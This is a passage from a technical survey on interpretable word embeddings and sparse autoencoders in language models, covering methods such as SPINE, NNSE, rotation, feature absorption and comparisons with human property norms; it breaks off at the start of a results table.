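The reported sparsity is an average and can mislead. In one set of 500-dimensional vectors, 98% of the values are zero, so a word has about ten active dimensions on average. Yet Faruqui and colleagues report that three animal words in that set share 102 active dimensions. Either animal words have far more active dimensions than average, or the two figures come from different settings.

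### SPINE

Subramanian and colleagues also started from ready-made vectors but converted them with a sparse autoencoder. It takes the 300 numbers for a word, with a little random noise added, passes them through a middle layer of 1,000 units, and is trained to rebuild the original 300. The outputs of the middle units form the word's new vector. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and clips the result to between 0 and 1, so the new vector is non-negative without a penalty to enforce it.

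Two penalties make the vectors sparse. The first applies when a unit's average activity over all words exceeds 0.15. This alone isn't enough, because a unit could avoid the penalty by having a value of 0.15 for every word. The second penalty is *z*(1 − *z*) for each value *z*. It is zero when *z* is 0 or 1 and highest at 0.5, so it pushes units to be fully on or fully off. If every unit reached the permitted average using only values of 0 and 1, the average word would have about 150 active dimensions, many more than the few characteristics in the Pittsburgh example.

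Subramanian and colleagues compared SPINE with the original vectors and with vectors made by Faruqui's method. Their intrusion sets had five words, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. GloVe is another popular set of dense vectors. The phrase task is to decide how a three-word phrase divides, as in "local (phone company)".

| Starting vectors | Version | Intruder found | Question type | Phrase structure | Word similarity (correlation) |
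|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | original | 23.0% | 82.8% | 73.1% | .67 |
| | Faruqui and colleagues | 28.2% | 89.2% | 70.3% | .67 |
| | SPINE | 68.4% | 88.2% | 74.9% | .65 |
| word2vec | original | 26.1% | 88.4% | 78.1% | .68 |
| | Faruqui and colleagues | 41.8% | 91.8% | 72.2% | .64 |
| | SPINE | 74.8% | 92.4% | 75.4% | .63 |

SPINE's dimensions were much easier to interpret, but its accuracy is more mixed than the paper's summary suggests. It beat the original GloVe vectors on all six classification tasks but beat the word2vec vectors on only three. It also matched human similarity ratings slightly less well than either set of vectors.

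The comparison with Faruqui's method also gives SPINE one advantage. Subramanian and colleagues chose their settings to maximise an automatic score for how well a dimension's top words go together, which is nearly what the intrusion test measures, while Faruqui and colleagues had chosen theirs for a word similarity task. Intrusion scores also depend heavily on procedure, so scores from different papers shouldn't be ranked against each other. Faruqui's vectors scored 71% in his own study and 28% to 42% in Subramanian's, probably in part because Faruqui tested the 25 dimensions that varied most in each set of vectors, while Subramanian and colleagues drew 300 at random.

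When Subramanian and colleagues used 2,000 or more dimensions, the vectors became more readable because the top words in each dimension went together even better, but accuracy on the tasks dropped severely. They mention the extreme case in which every word has its own dimension, which anybody could read but which would contain no information about which words are alike.

### Sparsity and non-negativity apart

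SPINE and NNSE impose both sparsity and non-negativity, so their success doesn't show which constraint matters. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Online Learning of Interpretable Word Embeddings*, imposed only non-negativity. They modified skip-gram, a word2vec method that learns vectors by predicting the words around each word, to keep every value at zero or above throughout training. People found the intruder in 32.62% of the sets from ordinary skip-gram, 94.80% of those from the non-negative version, and 92.00% of those from NNSE.

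Non-negativity alone seems to be enough, but the vectors may well have been sparse too. Skip-gram learns to distinguish real pairs of neighbouring words from random pairs, and it gives a pair with dot product *s* a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)) of being real. With signed vectors, an unrelated pair can have an *s* of −5, which gives a probability below 1%. With non-negative vectors, the lowest possible *s* is 0, which gives a probability of 50%, and *s* is 0 only when the two words share no non-zero dimensions. Training therefore pushes unrelated words onto different dimensions, which creates zeros without any sparsity penalty. Luo and colleagues don't report how many zeros their vectors had.

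Their results also show that non-negativity alone doesn't guarantee a high score. A simpler version, which just set negative values to zero after each training step, scored only 61.40%. The better version, which also produced non-negative vectors, scored 33 percentage points higher. It first shrank the step, usually until fewer than one dimension in 60 would have crossed zero.

In *Sparse Word Embeddings Using ℓ1 Regularized Online Learning*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2016) added a penalty on absolute values to another word2vec method. They reported more interpretable vectors with fewer than 10% of the values non-zero. This penalty allows negative values, so their result and Faruqui's suggest that sparsity helps even without non-negativity.

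The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from Park, Bak and Oh (2017), in *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability*, who made sparse vectors by Faruqui's method with and without the ban on negative weights. They had too many conditions for human judges. (*Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) likewise calls the intrusion test expensive, since people have to judge every dimension.) Instead they divided the average distance between the intruder and the top five words by the average distance among those five. A ratio of 1 means that the intruder fits in as well as the rest. The results for skip-gram vectors include a rotated version of the originals:

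| Vectors | Dimensions | Distance ratio | Word similarity (correlation) | Analogies of meaning | Analogies of grammar | Tone of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 300 | 1.258 | .374 | 66.8% | 65.2% | 74.1% |
| Sparse, signed | 3,000 | 1.089 | .390 | 64.0% | 59.4% | 75.1% |
| Sparse, non-negative | 3,000 | 1.081 | .384 | 56.6% | 48.0% | 76.1% |
| Original, rotated | 300 | 1.596 | .374 | 66.8% | 65.2% | 74.4% |

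Banning negative weights barely changed the ratio here. With GloVe vectors, the ratio rose only from 1.050 to 1.074. The ban did lower accuracy on analogies, such as finding the word that relates to *woman* as *king* does to *man*. The usual method for solving these subtracts one vector from another, and the result can contain negative numbers, which a non-negative vector cannot match. The two versions performed similarly on the other tasks.

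By this measure, both sparse versions are less readable than the dense originals, contrary to what Faruqui's human judges found. The measure may be at fault. If Park and colleagues calculated distances using the vectors they were testing, as their definition suggests, nearly all distances between sparse vectors are close to the maximum for unrelated words, and the ratio will be near 1 regardless of how well the words go together. The ratio is more reliable for comparing the two sparse versions with each other, or the rotated vectors with the originals.

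### Readable axes without zeros

The rotated vectors are harder to reconcile with the view that readability requires sparse, positive codes. Park and colleagues rotated the axes of the dense vectors but added no dimensions, allowed negative values and set nothing to zero. Because this rotation preserves the distances between words, the rise from 1.258 to 1.596 can come only from a change in which words rank highest on each dimension. Before rotation, the top words on one randomly chosen dimension were *money*, *toured*, *season*, *announced* and *banned*. After rotation, the top words on one such dimension were *paintings*, *portraits*, *painting*, *drawings* and *painter*.

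The technique comes from psychologists who use it to interpret questionnaires. It looks for the rotation that minimises a measure of complexity. The measure squares each word's values, multiplies every pair of squares, and adds up the products. A word at (0.71, 0.71) contributes 0.25 and a word at (1, 0) contributes nothing, so minimising the measure favours vectors with a few large values and many small ones. The measure can instead count complexity within each dimension, but this worked less well, with a ratio of 1.300 when used alone.

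The result shows that dense vectors already contained readable directions, which can be found without discarding any information. It doesn't show that sparsity is irrelevant, because the rotation is chosen to produce a weaker form of sparsity, in which small values take the place of zeros.

The top words at the negative ends of the dimensions had a ratio of 1.499, nearly as high as those at the positive ends, so negative values weren't an obstacle to interpretation either. But the two ends of a dimension were seldom both easy to interpret, and they usually weren't opposites. One dimension had *depends* and *rely* at one end and *on* and *upon*, which tend to follow them, at the other. A non-negative code would give each group its own dimension, which would make the groups easier to label but require more dimensions.

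No people judged these vectors, although the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes the test as human-grounded. A single experiment in which people scored rotated, sparse, and sparse non-negative vectors would be much better evidence than any of the comparisons above.

Rotation can also make axes more repeatable without necessarily making them readable. *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) compared two models trained in the same way on the Russian Wikipedia. The words at the extremes of the leading dimensions overlapped much more between the two models after a rotation by singular value decomposition. But Murphy's dense vectors also used axes from singular value decomposition, and people found them hard to interpret. In *Analytical Methods for Interpretable Ultradense Word Embeddings*, Dufter and Schütze (2019) instead rotated vectors to find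 particular interpretable dimensions, which they then used for tasks such as reducing bias.

### What replaced fixed word vectors

All these methods give a word the same vector wherever it appears, so SPINE's vector for *remote* has active dimensions for both mountain villages and buttons and keyboards. In 2018 two language models, ELMo and BERT, became widely used. They compute a new vector for each word in each sentence, so *remote* gets different vectors in "remote village" and "remote control". Later language models also do this, and fixed vectors lost most of their practical importance.

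Researchers remained interested in sparsity after moving on from these word vectors. *Sparsity Emerges Naturally in Neural Language Models* (2019) examined whether well-trained networks become roughly sparse without being forced to, and found that activity tends to be concentrated in fewer units when the input word is frequent. The autoencoder was the method that carried over most directly. Researchers now train networks much like SPINE on the internal activations of language models, where the input is a word in its context instead of an entry in a fixed vocabulary.

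## Sparse autoencoders in language models

Researchers who train sparse autoencoders on language models usually want sparse, non-negative codes for reasons unrelated to property lists. But the units they find, called latents, can look a lot like entries in such a list, so the argument from property-listing norms may seem to apply to them too.

### From activations to latents

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that reflects the token and the text before it. Individual positions in these vectors are often hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

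A sparse autoencoder re-describes an activation vector *x* in two steps:

f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

The encoder multiplies *x* by a table of weights *E*, adds a constant for each latent, and applies a rule σ that sets most of the results to zero. What remains is *f*, the values of the latents. Each column of *D* is a direction that belongs to one latent, and together the columns form the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's value, adds up the results and a constant vector *c*, and produces the rebuilt vector x̂. Bricken and colleagues trained both parts to minimise

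‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ,

which has the same two terms as the objective of Murphy and colleagues, an error and a penalty on the total weight. NNSE had to solve for each word's weights separately, though, while a trained encoder computes them in one step for any input.

The rule σ determines which latents stay on. The table below applies four rules to the same invented encoder results.

| Rule | What it keeps | Result for (2.1, 0.9, 0.3, −0.4, −3.0) |
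|---|---|---|
| ReLU | everything above zero | (2.1, 0.9, 0.3, 0, 0) |
| Top-k, with k = 2 | the two largest values | (2.1, 0.9, 0, 0, 0) |
| JumpReLU, with a threshold of 1 | everything above the threshold | (2.1, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| AbsTopK, with k = 2 | the two values furthest from zero | (2.1, 0, 0, 0, −3.0) |

Bricken and colleagues used ReLU. AbsTopK, a recent proposal, is the only one of the four activation rules that lets a latent be negative. With the other three, the directions in the dictionary can still contain negative numbers, as they could in NNSE.

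Dictionaries have grown. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on 8 billion vectors from a layer of 512 neurons and mostly analysed a version with 4,096 latents. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes autoencoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, with between about 16,000 and a million latents. These autoencoders use JumpReLU and a penalty that steers the number of active latents per token towards a chosen target, from 10 to 150. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the collection that December as a tool for debugging and auditing models.

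With 100 active latents out of about 16,000, the density is 0.6%, close to the 0.53% of McRae's norms. The match is a coincidence, because researchers choose both the number of active latents and the total. With 150 active latents out of a million, the density is only 0.015%, although more latents are active. McDougall and colleagues found that allowing more active latents improved the reconstruction and had little effect on how interpretable the latents were, so within this range a shorter description isn't noticeably easier to read.

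### Superposition as the reason for sparsity

Bricken and colleagues base their case for sparsity on superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more things than it has neurons by giving each one a direction that partly overlaps with others. For example, a network could represent three things with two neurons by using unit vectors 120 degrees apart in a plane. If only the first is present, its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU sets the two negative numbers to zero, which correctly leaves only the first. If all three are present equally, the vectors add up to zero and the information is lost. Overlapping directions are therefore useful only if few of them are present at once.

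*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) makes the same argument and treats finding the directions as the dictionary problem that Olshausen and Field had studied with photographs. Bricken and colleagues add the old hypothesis that many of the underlying causes of natural data are sparse. Neither argument relies on people's descriptions of concepts such as dogs and hammers.

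Non-negativity gets less justification. It comes from the ReLU in the encoder. Bricken and colleagues wanted the encoder to be similar to the network's own layers, which also use ReLUs, because they worried that a more powerful method might recover information from the activations that the network itself can't access.

They also had evidence that sparse activity alone doesn't make units readable. Before turning to autoencoders, they trained language models in which only one neuron in a layer could be active at a time, and individual neurons still responded to unrelated things. A small example shows why. Suppose a model has one on/off neuron and has to predict which of four equally likely tokens comes next, each signalled by its own clue. If the neuron responds only to the first clue, the model can predict the token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise has to split its probability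 evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to two of the clues, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron with two meanings. An autoencoder avoids this particular problem because its objective is to rebuild a vector rather than predict a token.

### What the latents have in common with property lists

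The best examples look like clear entries in a property list. One of Bricken's latents responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. At high values of the latent, the share is 98%. Removing the latent's contribution makes the model worse at predicting Arabic text, so the latent reflects something the model uses. No single neuron is equivalent to the latent, and the neuron that correlates best with it responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

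Bricken and colleagues say they chose this latent because Arabic script is easy to identify automatically. Broader evaluations usually have another language model read texts that activate a latent, write a description, and use that description to predict which other texts will activate it. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* reports that, by this kind of measure, the latents were more interpretable than the units found by comparable methods. McDougall and colleagues found that rarely active latents scored slightly better than frequently active ones, which supports a weak link between sparsity and readability.

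The resemblance is that only a few of the many latents are active at once, a good number have plausible names, and most are inactive on unrelated text. The training objective guarantees the sparse activity. The real finding is that so many latents can be plausibly named, since nothing in the objective refers to what people can describe.

### SpLiCE and the number 20

One method in this family does appeal to property lists. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) works with CLIP, a network that places images and text in a shared space. SpLiCE describes each image as a non-negative sum of a few entries, typically 5 to 20, from a dictionary of CLIP's vectors for 10,000 common words and 5,000 common two-word phrases from image captions. The dictionary is built from these words and phrases rather than learned, so every entry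 has a name from the start.

Bhalla and colleagues cite findings that participants describe concepts with up to 20 properties and that users best understand explanations with fewer than 32 concepts. The second finding is the better reason to keep descriptions sparse, because the figure of 20 depends on how researchers collect and trim the lists of properties. That figure is also about concepts such as *owl*, whereas SpLiCE describes particular photographs, in which an owl may appear with a barn, a fence and a sunset.

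They ban negative weights mainly for readability. They point out that "day" has an opposite, "night", but "tiger" has none, so a negative weight on "tiger" has no clear meaning. They also found that, even when a word has an antonym, CLIP's vectors for the two are not negatives of each other. Instead, they give antonyms separate dictionary entries, as in the code with one column for hot and another for cold.

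Allowing negative weights in SpLiCE made the rebuilt vectors slightly closer to the originals, but its words matched human captions less well because the negative ones often named things that weren't in the picture. This result is weaker than it looks, because people write captions about what is there, so a comparison with captions penalises any mention of an absence, however accurate. It shows that non-negative descriptions resemble the ones people give, which was already the premise, but it doesn't show whether CLIP represents absences.

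Two other details limit the comparison with property lists. SpLiCE subtracts the average image vector before selecting words, so a weight of zero is closer to "about average" than to "absent". Some of the words also describe an image's surroundings. Monarch butterflies are strongly linked to "lilac flowers" because nearly half of the monarch photographs in one test set contain purple flowers, but few people would list lilac flowers as a property of the butterfly.

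### Tokens instead of concepts

Unlike a property list, which describes a concept, an autoencoder describes one token at one point in a text. For example, when the model splits an Arabic character into two tokens, the Arabic latent typically responds only to the second, and a different latent responds to the first.

Many latents also represent things that nobody would list as a property of anything. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) examined autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and found latents that track how far a token is from the start of its sentence or paragraph. Other latents, near the model's output, make the next token more likely to begin with a certain letter.

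Some latents may have no fixed meaning. Sun and colleagues describe a pair that distinguished facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. They tested such pairs by pushing the model's activations towards one latent or the other and having a second language model judge which of the two meanings the resulting text matched. The judge rated 4.3% of the cases for this pair unclear when given example meanings from the same text, and 71.1% when given examples from other texts. They suggest that the pair tracks whichever topic is current. They can't rule out that it represents something general that is hard to name, but in either case a label such as "healthcare" would be wrong most of the time.

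A researcher has to combine the latents from many sentences about owls to get something like a row for *owl*. The number of latents in the row then depends on the number of sentences and on how often a latent must appear to be included, much as the length of a pooled property list depends on the number of participants and the cut-off.

### Opposites on one line

A conventional autoencoder doesn't allow negative values, so it needs two latents to capture both sides of a contrast that the model may represent on a single line. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, give the example of sentences that differ only in the word "man" or "woman". Their rule allows negative values, so one latent is positive for "man" and negative for "woman".

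Sun and colleagues found this kind of splitting in existing autoencoders. For each latent, they looked for a partner that pointed the opposite way in both the encoder and the decoder, and multiplied the two cosines. If both are −0.95, the score is about 0.90. Most latents that were active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9, which means they had a near-opposite in the same dictionary. The score rose strongly with how often a latent was active, and rare latents generally had no such partner. This fits Bhalla's remark about tigers. The ban on negative values probably matters little for a latent that responds to something specific, but it means that a common contrast takes up a second latent.

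Studies disagree on whether removing the ban improves the code overall. Zhu and colleagues trained autoencoders on four language models and report that AbsTopK reconstructed the activations more accurately than top-k and JumpReLU at most levels of sparsity. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found the opposite on another small language model, Pythia-160M, and on the vision model DINOv2, and suggests that differences in training may explain the conflict. It also notes that signed latents effectively double the dictionary's capacity without adding parameters. The fairer comparison would be with a top-k autoencoder that has twice as many latents, since it could replace each signed latent with two latents, only one of which is on at a time.

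Allowing negative values can also produce wrong descriptions. In the example with three directions at 120 degrees, the sum of the second and third is the negative of the first. If the model has combined the second and third, a signed autoencoder can reconstruct the vector with one active latent instead of two, and a sparsity penalty will favour that description even though it is wrong. A non-negative autoencoder rules it out because its latents can't take negative values.

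*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes a compromise in which each latent has a trainable threshold on each side of zero. The number of active latents can then vary from token to token, whereas AbsTopK fixes it.

### Latents that are active much of the time

Autoencoders also produce latents that are not sparse. Sun and colleagues call a latent dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens, and some are active on half. They tested whether dense latents are accidents of training or reflect something in the model. They took an autoencoder for a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, removed the directions spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It had hardly any dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of non-dense latents, the new autoencoder still had dense latents. The result was the same for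 autoencoders with about 16,000 and about 33,000 latents.

The activations therefore contain information that is present much of the time, and some of it has a clear function. One pair of dense latents tracked the model's uncertainty about the next token, and removing the pair's direction changed that uncertainty. A model needs some information at every token, including how far it is into a sentence, and there is no reason to expect a sparse code for such information. A similar caution came up in the mathematics of separating factors, for qualities that everything has to some degree, such as size.

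Dense latents are few but make up a good part of the description. The 21 dense latents for initial letters are 20% of the dense latents at that layer, so the layer has about 105, or 0.6% of the dictionary. Each is active on at least a tenth of tokens, so an average of at least ten are active per token, which matches the low end of the 10 to 20 characteristics that Murphy and colleagues took from the norms.

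Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents they found, and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse signals. McDougall and colleagues add a penalty on frequently active latents, and with an aggressive version of it no latent is active on more than 10% of tokens. The resulting dictionary is easier to read, but its sparsity is weaker evidence about the model. If the model does contain dense signals, as Sun and colleagues argue, the autoencoder must either rebuild them from other latents or leave them out.

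### General latents with gaps

People who describe a sparrow leave out "has blood" because it goes without saying. Sparse autoencoders also leave out general facts when a more specific one is present, but for a different reason. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*.

Their main example is spelling. In an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, one latent is active on most tokens that start with S and detects them with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases detected, and its maximum is 1.) But this latent is not active on "short", a word the model can spell. A latent for the word "short" is active instead. Its cosine similarity with the "starts with S" direction is only about a fifth of the main latent's, but it is about five times as active, so it contributes a similar amount along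 that direction. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" part of the "short" latent's direction, switching the latent off no longer had a significant effect on the model's spelling.

The sparsity penalty favors this arrangement. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" are two perpendicular directions of length 1. An autoencoder with a latent for each direction needs both latents to describe the word "short", and their activations sum to 2. If the "short" latent instead points halfway between the two directions, it can rebuild the same vector by itself with an activation of 1.41. The penalty falls and the reconstruction stays perfect, as long as the "starts with S" latent switches off for that word.

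Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data containing four known directions. When the four occurred independently, an autoencoder recovered them perfectly. They then made one direction, present in 5% of cases, occur only with another, present in 25%. The latent for the more common direction now stayed off whenever the latent for the rarer one was on, which lowers the average number of active latents from 0.40 to 0.35. They also found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones.

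Collins and Quillian proposed that people store a general fact only once. An autoencoder with feature absorption does nearly the reverse, copying the general fact into a more specific feature so that fewer features are active. A zero for "starts with S" can therefore mean either that the word doesn't start with S or that a more specific feature already encodes that it does. This makes the zero as ambiguous as an empty cell in the norms.

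The gaps are also harder to predict than people's omissions. One can guess that nobody will write "has blood", but not that a latent for the letter S will fail to activate on "short". Changing the size or sparsity of the dictionary didn't remove the problem. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the newer collection uses a Matryoshka loss to reduce it. This loss requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations reasonably well on its own, so general latents have to keep working even when more specific ones are available.

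### Circles and changing dictionaries

Some quantities can't be represented as positions on a line, even if negative values are allowed. Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that several language models represent the days of the week in order around one circle and the months around another. When they moved a model's internal representation to a different point on the circle, its answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday changed accordingly.

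An autoencoder can describe such a circle with seven latents, one for each day, which would be sparse, non-negative and easy to name. But the values of the latents would not show how the days are related, since only one is on at a time. The order of the days would appear only in the dictionary, where the directions for neighbouring days are 51 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.62, and those for days three apart have a cosine of −0.90. Someone who reads only the list of active latents would miss this order, which the model uses to count forward.

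The latents in a dictionary also depend on its size. Chanin and colleagues found one autoencoder with two latents for tokens that start with L, one for upper case and one for lower case. Both are sensible, and so is a single latent for the letter. Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that there is no correct size at which this splitting stops. They found that larger dictionaries contain information that smaller ones miss. They also found that a second autoencoder can break latents down, for example "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". These pieces look more like listed properties than the original latent does.

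Autoencoders of the same size can also learn different latents in different training runs. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that autoencoders with about 131,000 latents, trained on the same data from different random starting points, shared only about 30% of their latents. By contrast, when Bricken and colleagues trained a second language model and a new autoencoder on it, they found a latent for Arabic script whose activity correlated at .91 with the original's. Latents for distinctive, easily defined things are probably the most likely to recur, so a hand-picked example gives too favourable an impression of the whole dictionary. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether models are really made of such units or the units are a convenient description.

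### Practical tasks

A description could be useful even if it isn't unique. According to *Tree SAE* (2026), researchers use sparse autoencoders to steer models, compare them and trace how they reach their outputs. SpLiCE allows simple editing. When Bhalla and colleagues set the weights for "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero, accuracy at detecting glasses in photographs of people fell from 88% to 69%, while accuracy at classifying gender fell only from 97% to 96%.

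Comparisons with simpler methods have been less encouraging. Chanin and colleagues trained an ordinary linear classifier to detect each initial letter, and no latent in any of the Gemma autoencoders matched it on average. For steering, the usual simpler method is the difference in means. A researcher averages the activations for examples with a concept, subtracts the average for examples without it, and uses the result as a direction. Zhu and colleagues compared this method with three kinds of autoencoder for making models safer. In each cell below, the first number is the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the second is the score on HarmBench, where higher means safer responses to harmful requests.

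| Model and layer | Unsteered | JumpReLU | Top-k | AbsTopK | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, layer 18 | 77.3 / 17.0 | 75.0 / 79.1 | 75.2 / 78.2 | 75.9 / 81.3 | 75.8 / 80.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 20 | 77.3 / 17.0 | 75.7 / 78.5 | 75.0 / 77.0 | 76.4 / 79.0 | 76.4 / 80.0 |
| Gemma2-2B, layer 12 | 52.2 / 19.0 | 48.8 / 69.5 | 49.1 / 69.8 | 51.3 / 70.2 | 51.0 / 70.8 |
| Gemma2-2B, layer 16 | 52.2 / 19.0 | 48.2 / 69.8 | 48.5 / 70.2 | 51.0 / 71.7 | 50.8 / 72.0 |

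All the methods made the models much safer. The difference in means, a single direction with no sparsity or non-negativity constraint, beat both non-negative autoencoders on both tests in every row. AbsTopK roughly tied with it. Many of the gaps are about a point or less and may be due to chance. The task also suits signed directions, because refusing and complying are natural opposites, and the models are small by current standards. Still, these results don't suggest that sparse, positive latents are the best way to control a concept that a researcher has already chosen.

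The 2026 evidence on signed latents is also mixed. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, AbsTopK reconstructed activations less accurately, but its latents still identified concepts chosen in advance with 90.6% accuracy on Pythia-160M. Negative values evidently don't prevent latents from matching concepts that people can name.

Defenders reply that these comparisons don't test the method for its intended purpose. The difference in means requires labelled examples and finds one direction at a time, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, while an autoencoder finds thousands of candidates without anyone specifying what to look for. *Position* recommends this use in its full title, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. Bhalla and colleagues give a modest example of finding a pattern in a standard set of images without having to suspect it beforehand. SpLiCE's most common words for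 the class "woman" included "bra" and "swimwear", and a check by hand found that at least 70 of the 600 images showed women in bikinis, in underwear or partly undressed.

For discovery, readable latents matter more than complete or unique ones, and a gap such as the one at "short" does less harm than it would in a detector of deception. But this only supports using autoencoders to generate hypotheses, which researchers then have to check by other means. McDougall and colleagues still consider it an open problem whether there are practical tasks for comparing autoencoders with simple baselines, and how well autoencoders would do on them. They write that they are now less excited about designing new kinds of autoencoder than about using existing ones to debug strange behaviour in models.

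## Direct comparisons of machine dimensions with human property lists

Some sparse-autoencoder latents look like entries in a property list, but a researcher can make almost any dictionary look that way by picking the examples. Published norms allow a fairer test because somebody else chose the properties. Researchers have used them to study three questions that are easy to confuse: whether a program can predict a concept's properties from its vector, whether a single dimension matches a single property, and whether a model asked to list a concept's properties gives the same ones as people.

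### Predicting properties from a vector

A researcher trains a small classifier to find out whether the vector for *owl* contains "has wings". The classifier multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total *t* into a probability with 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)). Training adjusts the weights until concepts listed as having wings in the norms get probabilities near 1 and the others near 0. The researcher then tests the classifier on concepts outside the training set.

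Rubinstein and colleagues (2015) reported that word vectors predict category properties, such as "is a bird", better than other attributes. Lucy and Gauthier (2017), in *Are distributional representations ready for the real world?*, examined those other attributes more closely. They trained a classifier for each of 775 properties in the norms of Devereux and colleagues, leaving out properties with fewer than five concepts because a classifier can't learn much from so few examples. They scored each classifier by F1, given here as a percentage.

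Properties such as "is a boat", "is seafood" and "is a tool" scored above 50%, while "is triangular", "is curved", "has a string" and "is chewy" scored below. Properties that name a category or a function had a clearly higher median score than perceptual ones in two of three sets of vectors, but the difference in the third set could have been due to chance. One of the well-predicted properties was "does not fly", so a classifier can detect a negative property in vectors that nobody designed to store one.

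The scores for two sets of vectors, made by different methods from different texts, correlated at .83. One explanation is that people seldom write that a thing is curved, so any method that learns from text will miss it. Another is that the norms are incomplete, so a classifier that correctly predicts whiskers for an otter is marked wrong if nobody listed them. Lucy and Gauthier couldn't separate the two explanations.

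Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025), in *Seeing What Tastes Good*, reduced the second problem by having GPT-4o judge which of 1,854 objects have each of 278 properties from McRae's norms. The number of concepts with the property "tastes good" rose from 28 to 335. They then trained classifiers on vectors from text models and image models. The scores below are average F1 in percentage points, minus the score a classifier would get by guessing from each property's frequency.

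| Model | Learned from | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, untrained | nothing | 15.4 |
| GloVe | text | 39.1 |
| DeBERTa v3 | text | 45.5 |
| Gemma 2B | text | 49.8 |
| Swin-V2 | images | 47.0 |
| SigLIP | images with text | 50.1 |

Gemma, a small language model, beat the older GloVe vectors by more than ten points. Some of that lead may reflect agreement between two language models, since GPT-4o supplied the answers. But such agreement can't explain why Swin-V2, which learned from images without labels, did nearly as well. Image models also matched or beat text models on many properties about a thing's function or background facts, which one would expect people to learn mostly from text.

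A likely reason is that a classifier can predict a property without detecting it. Nearly everything that tastes sweet is food, so a classifier that recognises food will do well on "tastes sweet" with no information about taste. Oneata and colleagues checked this by measuring how far the concepts with each property fall into a single broad category. That share correlated with the classifier's score at between .49 and .59 for most of the trained models. However, Sommerauer and Fokkens found in 2018 that word vectors also reliably encode some properties shared by concepts in different categories, such as "is dangerous".

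*Prediction is not Explanation* is more sceptical. Its main method predicts all 2,526 of McRae's properties at once from BERT's input vectors, then compares the ten highest-ranked properties for each concept with the listed ones. The average F1 was 0.25. When the researchers gave every concept wrong categories, so that a raven might be a fruit and a building, the score fell only to 0.23. When they replaced each concept's properties with the same number of random ones, it was still 0.10.

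These controls also need careful interpretation. Category names are only a few of a concept's 13 or so properties, so scrambling them couldn't have lowered the score by much. If the random properties had all been equally likely, ten guesses would earn an F1 of only about 0.005. But the shuffled table probably kept common properties common, so a program could score higher by predicting those for every concept.

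The most informative control predicts McRae's table from itself. It scored only 0.27, barely above BERT's 0.25, even though the task should be easy. Two-thirds of the properties belong to only one concept, so the program can't have learned them if that concept is in the test, but they fill only about 23% of the non-zero cells. The method also compresses everything into 25 numbers, which probably limits the score more. The 0.25 is therefore a poor measure of how much BERT's vectors contain, and the same limit may not apply to studies that train a separate classifier for each property.

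*Prediction is not Explanation* concludes that such methods detect which concepts are similar but can't show that a vector contains particular properties. A simpler problem for the argument about sparse codes is that a classifier works equally well after the vectors are rotated. Suppose a robin is (1, 0), a bicycle is (0, 1), and the classifier for "has wings" has weights (8, 0) and a constant of −4. The totals are 4 for the robin and −4 for the bicycle, which give probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02. After a 45-degree rotation, the vectors are about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and weights of about (5.66, 5.66) with the same constant give the same probabilities. The classifier is just as accurate, but it now uses two dimensions instead of one.

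### Matching single dimensions to single properties

The analogy depends on whether one dimension is enough. Derby, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *Using sparse semantic embeddings learned from multimodal text and image data*, tested this with the norms of Devereux, a member of the team. They started with dense vectors from two text methods, GloVe and word2vec, and from a vision network. The image vectors summarised the network's activations over up to 1,000 pictures per word, taking either the average or the maximum of each number. They also joined each kind of text vector to each kind of image vector, making eight dense sets in all.

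They then used NNSE, Murphy and colleagues' method, to make a sparse, non-negative version of each set. For the combined sets, they used an extension that finds a single sparse code from which one dictionary rebuilds the text vector and another rebuilds the image vector. The sparse sets had 200 dimensions (1,000 for images alone), while the dense sets had 1,000 to 7,144.

They first ran the usual prediction test, with these average F1 scores out of 100:

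| Source of the vectors | Dense | Sparse, non-negative |
|---|---|---|
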